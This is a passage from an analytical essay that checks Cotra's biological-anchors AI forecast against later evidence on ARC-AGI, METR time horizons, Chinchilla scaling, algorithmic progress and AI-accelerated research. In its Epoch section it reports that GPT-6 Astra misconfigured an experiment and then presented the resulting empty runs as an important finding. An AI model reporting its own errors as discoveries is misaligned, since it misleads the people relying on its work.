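Training on a test puzzle's examples can also be a deliberate strategy, called test-time training, in which a program briefly adjusts a model's parameters for each new puzzle. The method reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 contest. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that these temporary adjustments work better than in-context learning on such puzzles.

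NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with this approach. Its model had 4 billion parameters and solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about $0.20 each. The model learns something from a few examples after its main training has ended, which is closer to what the forecast's critics need than a network that can do nothing without a familiar label. But the model started from a language model, whose own training counts toward the total, and the team first trained it on many artificial puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a more recent attempt at ARC-AGI-2 that also relies on openly available language models.

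Practice on artificial puzzles also makes it harder to tell whether the test puzzles are still new to a model. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers of large models, deliberately or not, have covered the space of possible puzzles so densely that their models need little adaptation. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told the model what the numbers stood for.

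The Foundation therefore changed the format. ARC-AGI-3, which opened in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar objects such as keys, and tried to keep the games from resembling existing ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it. Those who finished took a median of about eight minutes.

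The scoring measures attempts directly. For each level, it takes the number of actions a capable human player needed, divides that by the number the AI used, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the person gets 1% for the level. At launch, the best large model scored 0.5%. This is the closest thing to a standard test of learning a board game in an afternoon, although eight minutes is much shorter.

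A small network had already done better than the large models in a preview contest in the summer of 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, used a network with four convolutional layers, a standard design for processing images. While playing, it learned to predict which actions would change the screen and favoured them. It scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels. The network needed no store of general knowledge and did much of its learning during the game, so it does well on size and compute.

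However, it needs many attempts. The Foundation says the two leading entries tried as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that did no learning at all. It kept a map of the screens it had visited and worked systematically through the actions it had not yet tried. It completed a median of 30 out of 52 levels, came third on the private leaderboard and easily beat the language-model agents of the time. A good score in the preview is therefore little evidence of quick learning. For the full version, the designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries.

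A small model that matched people on ARC-AGI-3 would be the strongest result so far, because the games are new and the score penalises trial and error. It would still be a short-horizon success by Cotra's definitions. It would meet four of the conditions but would not show whether the same model could learn from feedback that takes hours.

The table gives the verdict on each candidate.

| Model | Small size | Low training compute | New tasks with slow feedback | Human-like number of attempts | Above trend | Verdict |
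|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | Yes | Little play, but a new network for each game | No: existing games, weak where rewards are rare | Partly: beat people in 14 of 26 games | Partly: about fourfold in a year | A better hand-written learning method |
| Gato (2022), 1.2 billion parameters | Yes | No: about three times the formula's one-second figure | No: short tasks, few of them new | No: up to 500 demonstrations | No | Many skills, slow to add more |
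| Adaptive Agent (2023), 353 million | Yes | About what the formula predicts | Partly new, but 10 to 40 seconds per attempt | Yes | No earlier scores to compare | The closest, within a narrow family of worlds |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model and Tiny Recursive Model (2025), 27 million and 7 million | Yes | Cheap, as the formula predicts | No: trained on the test puzzles' examples | No: few examples, but long training on altered copies | For their size only | Efficient puzzle solvers that must retrain for each new puzzle |
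| NVARC (2025), 4 billion | Yes | No: starts from a trained language model | New puzzles, but only minutes long | Partly: few examples, after much similar practice | Won its contest | Learns after training, with expensive preparation |
| StochasticGoose (2025) | Yes | Yes | New games, but only minutes long | No: wide trial and error | Above the language models of 2025 | Effective search more than quick learning |

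## Did long tasks turn out to need long training episodes?

None of the small models has learned a task that takes hours to judge, so they don't test Cotra's assumption about slow feedback. Large models can, because by November 2026 the best public ones could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. If developers had to train them on enormous numbers of day-long attempts, Cotra was right to expect a steep rise in training compute. If practice on shorter tasks was enough, her medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors overestimate the compute needed.

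### Two kinds of horizon

The evidence about long tasks comes mainly from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR reports each model's task time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. This differs from Cotra's training horizon, which is how long it takes to get useful feedback during training.

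Training episodes and the tasks they prepare a system for can differ enormously in length. Each piece of feedback in the nematode's evolution took a worm's whole lifetime, yet the worm can't do anything that would take a person an hour. A network that learns only by predicting the next word has a training horizon of about a second, but if it learns enough from text, it might do a job that takes a programmer all day.

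The units also differ, because METR counts the hours a person would need, while Cotra counts the model's own subjective time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A task that takes a person a day may therefore take a model only a few subjective hours.

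### How METR measures a model

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

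Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's task time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If h were 27 hours and b were 1, the model would complete 90% of three-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks.

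The 50% chance is an average over tasks of that length, some of which a model may complete every time and others never. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also excludes long jobs that are really many short ones. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

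In March 2025 the longest task time horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 they had doubled more slowly, a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

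The trend is more certain than any single estimate. Cotra, who now works at METR, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours early in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few long tasks. After an expansion that METR (2026) described in January, 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite added longer tasks, but Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of its human completion times are estimates.

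Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect the length of the time horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

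Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A forecaster who treats every tenfold increase as equal progress will misread the early part of the curve.

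METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people METR times don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knew the code might need much less time. METR has found similar growth in other fields but very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

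### How much long practice did these models get?

These models are trained in two main stages. They first learn to predict text, as GPT-3 did. They then go through reinforcement learning, in which a program sets the reward by checking the model's answer or running tests on its code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises reporting that this second stage has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

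If a model is rewarded only at the end of an attempt, the whole attempt is one data point, and it can be quite long in subjective time, which is how Cotra measures it. At about three tokens a second, roughly the reading speed she assumed, writing 10,000 tokens takes almost an hour, and writing 100,000 takes more than nine hours. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, commonly produce thousands or tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem. So some of their training already falls within her medium horizon, which starts at 17 minutes, even though a computer may finish the attempt in a few minutes of real time.

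But a few long attempts are cheap. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is expensive because it requires every data point to be long, and her formula suggests that developers must be far from training that way. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters, about six times as many as GPT-3, needs about 6.8 trillion data points. The costs below assume that the model runs at her usual ratio of 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, and they use her assumption about the price of computing in 2026.

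| Training horizon | Training compute, 2020 methods | Cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $400 million |
| One hour | 7 × 10^29 FLOP | $1.4 trillion |
| 27 hours | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | $37 trillion |

Astral Codex Ten reports that the physical compute in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, six years of growth from GPT-3 gives roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP. This is three times the figure in the first row, a thousandth of the second and a thirty-thousandth of the third. A developer who used all of it on hour-long attempts could run about six billion of them, but the formula requires nearly seven trillion.

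Better training methods close part of this gap. According to the same account, they have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, or about 700-fold over six years. That would make the one-hour row almost feasible, but the 27-hour row would still require about 40 times too much compute. So models learned to do some day-long tasks with far less day-long feedback than Cotra's formula requires, whatever mixture of short and long attempts each company used.

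This counts against the strict form of the medium-horizon anchor, in which nearly all the feedback arrives after hours or days. It fits better with Cotra's alternative, in which many quick lessons and a few slow ones average out to a short horizon. If a forecaster thinks METR's results are twice as likely under the short-horizon anchor as under the medium-horizon one, Cotra's odds of 2 to 3 for the short-horizon anchor over the medium-horizon one become 4 to 3. A much larger factor would be hard to defend, because the medium-horizon anchor is also consistent with good performance on tasks that a computer can check.

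The long-horizon anchor has barely been tested. Its range starts at about a week and a half of continuous subjective time, or some 280 hours, and most of METR's tasks are far shorter. They also require less learning than the work Cotra had in mind. Before a model starts a coding task, its training has already covered the programming language, the common tools and thousands of similar programs. Completing a day-long programming task therefore does not show whether the model could learn unfamiliar work over months. It does make it somewhat more plausible that training on tasks lasting hours will carry over to tasks lasting weeks.

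### Is the "seconds" anchor ruled out?

In his 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander drew the opposite conclusion about the short horizon. He pointed out that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and that they were moving through the range of hours and about to reach a day. Since they are not yet transformative, he wrote, METR's data rule out the "seconds" anchor. He also thought that years were unlikely to be necessary, because people can divide most long projects into stages of less than a year. (He asks whether the average employee even stays at an AI company that long.)

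His argument works if the anchor means that a transformative model only has to perform tasks lasting a few seconds. Alexander reads it roughly this way, as the length of planning the finished model needs. Cotra's anchor instead claims that feedback after seconds or minutes is enough to train a model that can do transformative work, including work that takes months. Somebody who believed this would hope to see, along the way, a model that learned mostly from quick feedback and then completed day-long tasks.

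The short-horizon anchor could still fail, but testing it properly takes more effective compute than training runs have used so far. Its median is 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods. By the figures Alexander cites, effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, so six years of growth from GPT-3 gives about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the median. At that rate, the largest training runs would pass the median in late 2027 or 2028. If they went well beyond it and the models still could not transform the economy, the anchor would lose much of its weight. The models' failure to do so yet is only mild evidence against it.

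Alexander makes a better-supported observation in the same post. Growth in task time horizons sped up around 2024, when companies began to let models reason at length before answering. Predicting text had not produced that speed-up by itself. The strictest version of the short horizon, in which next-word feedback is enough, therefore looks less likely than a version that adds some longer practice at the end of training.

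### Can a model learn an office job from games and code?

Cotra had been arguing about this in public before most of METR's results came in. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, from April 2025, is a discussion between her and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change the world over decades. They discussed how far training in easy settings could replace experience of real work.

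Narayanan thought the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. For example, a travel-booking agent has to encounter real failures to learn from them, so its developers must wait for those failures to happen, and customers may not want to be the ones it practises on. He accepted that models could learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing a rule for each one, but he thought much of that learning would have to happen inside real organisations.

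Cotra asked what would happen if meta-learning became very effective and most training used games, code and other simulations. In her example, after ten million rounds of practice on video games, a model might need only 10,000 long pieces of real-world experience, instead of 10 million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. She thought companies were attempting this and could succeed.

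If each piece of experience lasted a month, 10 million pieces would take about 830,000 lawyers a year to produce. Ten thousand would take 830 lawyers, which one very large firm could supply. If 10 million were needed, a developer would have to release an unfinished product across much of a profession, and everybody could watch it improve. If 10,000 were enough, the model could be almost finished when it was released. Cotra preferred the first case for safety reasons, since problems would appear while they were still small.

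Cotra and Narayanan agreed on much of the evidence that would settle the matter. Narayanan said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or a truly convincing simulation, would count against his view. The best experiment would be to develop, mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Cotra asked about a general personal assistant, arriving in 2025 or 2026, that could book flights and send emails well enough that Narayanan would want to use it. He said that would be a big shift for him.

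They disagreed about why agents were still unreliable. Narayanan distinguished reliability from capability, and had seen nothing to suggest that more compute alone would make agents reliable. He also stressed the consequences of mistakes. A research report tool can be useful even if it makes a few errors, while a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing has spent someone's money. Cotra suspected that agents were unreliable because they were missing one or two abilities, namely noticing their own errors and learning from little data. If those abilities reached human level, developers might not have to use huge amounts of practice to remove failures one by one.

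Narayanan had a small test of whether models understand their situation. He played rock-paper-scissors with each new model and let it go first, so he always won. When he asked why he was so good, the model would suggest that he could read robot minds. He doubted that better reasoning would make up for this sort of gap in understanding, though he said experiments could persuade him otherwise.

Neither Cotra nor Narayanan knew of a good measurement of the ability they were arguing about. Cotra had looked for tests of quick learning but found it hard to confirm that a model did not already know the material. Narayanan mentioned an experiment in which a model learns a new language from a phrasebook. Cotra had seen it and was not satisfied, because the model did not become fluent.

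Results since then partly support both of them. METR's figures show transfer from shorter programming tasks to longer ones, which supports Cotra, but only in a field where computers can check the work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark, in a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, so it could easily have missed a change. If these results are taken at face value, the gains have mostly been on tasks similar to those that companies train their models on.

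### Work that no program can check

Epoch AI also tested models more directly. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

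The top-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is less impressive than it looks, since the models may have met the easier requirements and Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

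Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a second round in November, which included both of these newer models. Again, none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept to their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% in the first to 82% in the second, about a month later, so the failures may not last long.

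These failures resemble the missing ability that Cotra described. A researcher who saw that a fifth of the runs were empty would suspect the setup before announcing a discovery. But the failures are poor evidence for a long training horizon, because someone at Epoch could have spotted the token problem within minutes and a trainer would not have had to wait weeks to correct it. Training is difficult here because no program can easily recognise a good research plan or a clear graphic. Cotra's formula accounts for how long feedback takes, but not for how easily anyone can judge the work.

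OpenAI's results from its own research work support the same conclusion. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs, where it is fairly clear what to look for, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

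The gap looks larger at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's data. The METR-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact multiples are doubtful because he inferred the models' METR horizons from their scores on Epoch's index, and some critics replied that certain internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

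METR's November tests included some work of this kind. Models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. If that improvement came from practice on code and mathematics, it is an early case of the transfer Cotra described. If it came from companies paying experts to grade thousands of research plans, Narayanan's speed limit still applies, and each new profession will need its own graders.

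## Which of the forecast's assumptions held up?

Cotra began revising her forecast years before any AI model could do a day-long task. In 2022, about two years after finishing the report, she moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in 2020) and 60% by 2050. These were personal probabilities that she expected to keep changing, and only some of her reasons for the revision involved the forecasting model's inputs.

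### Why Cotra moved to 2040

Her most important reason was that she had changed her mind about what the first transformative model would have to do. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of machine-learning research would be enough. Suppose human researchers need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If they first build AI developers that make the field ten times faster, those ten years of work would take about one.

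Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. Cotra's formula implies that a model with a tenth of the parameters that does a tenth of the computation per subjective second needs about 63 times less training compute. Her assumptions for the early 2030s have effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a project could train the smaller model four or five years sooner than the larger one.

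By 2022 she had seen little evidence that anyone could train an efficient learner with less compute than she had predicted, so she thought her prediction about meta-learning had held. But she no longer thought the first transformative models would need meta-learning. Programming models could train on all the public code on the internet, companies' private code and even recordings of engineers' keystrokes. They could then speed up AI research by doing work similar to what they had trained on, and efficient learners would come later.

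Cotra gave two examples of results that would count as evidence against her view of learning. One was a model trained on several video games that could then learn to play a new one decently in a few hours. The other was a model that did well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. She did not count EfficientZero, because it needed two hours to learn things about a game that a person works out in 15 to 60 seconds, such as the fact that the paddle moves left and right. A reader thought this comparison was unfair, since the person has already spent years watching things move and collide. Adaptive Agent came closer to Cotra's first example the following year, but its tasks were much shorter and simpler than most video games.

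Cotra also gave weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough for transformative AI. The median training horizon in her short-horizon anchor was 32 seconds, while a language model's is about one second. Using one second cuts the estimated training compute about 30-fold and moves the forecast date nearly four years earlier. She expected developers to follow the original training with some reinforcement learning, using far less data.

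The forecast's estimate of the price of computing in 2020 was also wrong. Cotra corrected it by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to nearly ten. A dollar bought almost 10^18 FLOP in 2020 instead of 10^17, which shifts the forecast by about two and a half years.

Her remaining reasons were that deep learning had not hit a wall, and that models had improved on some benchmarks much faster than forecasters expected. One commenter replied that most of the surprise came from two tests, MATH and MMLU, on which developers had combined fairly simple techniques with massive compute. Such progress is poor evidence that automating researchers' work would speed up the field, because computers would still take just as long to run the experiments.

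One of several reasons for later dates was that language models had fewer commercial uses beyond novelty than Cotra expected. That reason no longer holds. By December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together earning revenue at a rate of about $30 billion a year, nearly twice what she had predicted a year earlier.

She acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier report look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to revise her dates too little. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and almost all the criticism she heard was that her dates were too late.

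Readers also found it odd that, in the new numbers, the chance of success is almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040, then drops to 1% a year for the next decade. Cotra defended some drop because spending on training was growing too fast to continue for long, and the yearly chance of success would fall once that growth slowed. One reader agreed that it would slow at some point, but replied that such a steep drop made sense only if she was fairly sure the slowdown would happen right around 2040.

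### The Chinchilla result

Another reason for later dates was a finding about training data, although people disagreed about whether it supported later or earlier dates. In Cotra's formula, the number of data points grows as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers get the most from a fixed amount of compute if data grows in direct proportion to parameters.

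DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It beat an earlier DeepMind model that was four times as large and had used about the same compute. By that ratio, OpenAI would have done better to use GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

Under Cotra's formula, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about two data points per parameter. The new rule raises this to 20, so the model needs about nine times as much data and compute, which delays the forecast date by more than two years.

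Several readers thought the discovery of a better recipe should make the forecast date earlier. Developers could still follow the old recipe and get the old results, so the discovery could not increase the compute needed for any given level of performance. Cotra had set the size of the model by comparing it with a brain, then asked how much data a model of that size should have. If a forecaster fixes the level of performance instead, the better recipe reaches it with less compute.

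One reader added that a brain can't easily get more data, because that would take a longer life. Evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be if experience were easier to get, and a smaller model with more data might do as well. Another reader replied that even if the smaller model had the same skills today, a larger network would learn faster from the same new experience. That difference in learning speed matters a great deal if a transformative model has to learn unfamiliar work, but much less if automating AI research is enough.

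The readers who saw the Chinchilla result as a reason for earlier dates had the better argument. The extra training compute is needed only if a transformative model has to be about as large as Cotra guessed, and the result is a reason to think a smaller one might be enough.

Some also worried that developers would run out of text. In 2022, one estimate put the public supply at about 3.2 trillion tokens, while a reader calculated that Cotra's median model needed 22 trillion data points. Other readers expected developers to draw on audio and video, or to learn to use data more efficiently once it became scarce. A shortage of text has not stopped models from improving since then.

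### Growth in effective compute

The 2020 forecast assumes that prices, budgets and algorithms each change at a fixed pace, regardless of progress in AI. But useful AI attracts more research money, and AI that can do research adds to the research effort. Tom Davidson included both effects in a 2023 extension of the model. In it, each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and AI contributes more of the effort as it learns to do more tasks. His central estimate was that AI able to automate every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to automate 20% of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

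In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions with data that Epoch AI had collected in the meantime. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. (By coincidence, 3.6-fold is also Epoch's figure for the growth of physical compute alone.)

The forecast's assumptions about spending and hardware held up fairly well. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that year, cost about $400 million. She assumed that a dollar would buy about 32% more computing each year, and Epoch measured at least 35%. She and Davidson left out the length of training runs, which increased.

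The large error was in algorithmic progress. The forecast assumed that better methods would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but by Epoch's figures they made it three times as efficient each year.

The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow a trillionfold at each rate. That is roughly the increase needed to get from GPT-3's training compute to the medium-horizon and long-horizon estimates, which are 10^11 and 3 × 10^14 times as large.

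| Rates used | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 assumptions | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 years |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

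The last column is the number of orders of magnitude divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor: 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) is about 22 years, and 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) is about 12 years. Counting from 2020, the trillionfold increase arrives in about 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one. Cotra's median is later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow. In her model, spending rises quickly until 2025 and more slowly after that, and the savings from better algorithms eventually run out.

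To come close to current expectations, the forecast needed a much higher limit on algorithmic savings as well as a faster rate of progress. Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought it very close, but Cotra allowed algorithms to reduce the medium-horizon requirement only a thousandfold. At her rate this takes about 20 years, so the savings would have reached the limit by around 2040, before a project could afford the anchor's median in the mid-2040s. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the savings would reach the limit by the end of 2026, and the mid-2040s date would hardly change. If the limit is also removed, and her assumptions about prices and budgets stay the same, affordable compute passes the median in about 2032.

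When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to about 2030. The new growth rates alone moved it to late 2034. Much of the rest came from Crox's judgement that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Crox called this the more debatable change and admitted that the percentage was hard to support with data. Because the corrected model relies on that judgement, its match with the dates people now expect is less impressive than it looks.

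### How one image study produced the low figure

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of how much computation newer networks needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model. That amount halved every 16 months, so efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year. She had also seen figures showing that better software halved the solving time for a type of mathematical optimisation problem every 13 months for two decades. In Christiano's summary for her, a 2013 survey of six fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

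She then chose a slower rate than the image study's. If she had used the study's 1.7-fold figure, the trillionfold increase would have taken 18 years instead of 22. This adjustment caused part of the error, but using an unsuitable measurement caused more of it.

By the standards of 2019, matching the accuracy of a 2012 image model was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the large savings. Astral Codex Ten reports later research showing that algorithmic progress can appear ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Training the most capable model is always a hard task. Hernandez and Brown had already found shorter halving times for some language and game-playing systems than for image recognition.

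Cotra expected many readers to change her numbers for algorithms, but the model gave her little reason to worry about them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, was among the critics who thought fixed values for these growth rates made the forecast overconfident. He also guessed correctly, with two more years of data than Cotra had, that algorithms would improve faster than she expected.

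Cotra could have given equal probability to yearly improvements of 1.3, 1.7 and 3 times. With her other growth rates unchanged and no limit on the savings, the trillionfold increase would then have taken about 22, 18 or 13 years. A third of the probability would have fallen on an arrival in the early 2030s, and she would have seen from the spread that this input deserved more study. Instead, in 2020 she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

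### Can algorithmic progress be measured with one number?

Epoch's threefold rate is also less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes the yearly fall in the cost of developing a model to better data as well as new training techniques. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 at what Epoch presumes was a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek had improved the way its models store earlier text, activated only part of the network for each token, and trained the model to predict several tokens at once. But if some of the better data comes from the outputs of larger models, part of the saving reflects compute that someone else has already used.

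A deeper problem is that some improvements work only at large scale. The Chinchilla rule is an example, because the waste from following the older rule increases with the size of the training run. Comparing small models would therefore show little of the large gain that would appear between the largest models of 2020 and 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way. If so, that progress would slow when training runs stopped growing.

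In that case, the two growth rates in the table aren't independent, and extending the 10.7-fold figure into the 2030s requires explaining where the physical compute will come from. Crox expected spending to keep growing at its current rate only until about 2030, when the data centres for the next generation of models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Research also needs compute for experiments, which is another reason slower compute growth could hold back algorithmic progress. Crox also doubted that algorithmic gains always act like a multiplier on compute, which the term "effective compute" assumes.

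This uncertainty matters more for predicting future progress than for judging the 2020 forecast. Models improved much faster than a rate of 1.3-fold a year implied, whether the gains came from better methods, better data or larger training runs.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Until late 2026, there was little sign of the feedback that Davidson had added. Earlier that year, Astral Codex Ten wrote that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) had barely begun to have an effect. Stronger evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

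A METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster improvement, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

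The size of the effect is very uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much research labour would have to speed up for overall AI progress to double in speed. A model's capability depends on both training compute and software, so if only software has sped up, it has to be improving two to three times as fast. Finding software improvements takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, which is four to nine times. Because each new idea is harder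 to find than the last, she thought the current labour speedup might be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a twelvefold gain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this is due to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments, which METR's argument about training compute does not cover. One of the models Tadepalli uses is

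software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both double in this model, progress doubles too, and nearly half of the gain comes from the extra compute. After accounting for such an expansion, Tadepalli estimates that AI contributes less than 50% of the acceleration.

Davidson saw the report as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. A doubling of speed is evidence against the view of economists who thought a shortage of computing power would block such gains almost immediately. The shortage could still become a problem later, when researchers have more ideas than they can test.

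The 2020 forecast left out AI's ability to speed up its own development, an effect that is real even at the low end of METR's range. But this omission explains little of the forecast's error so far, because Crox's comparison covered the years to 2025, when AI was contributing little to research. Better methods were already making training about three times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times Cotra had assumed.

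### Cotra's more recent dates

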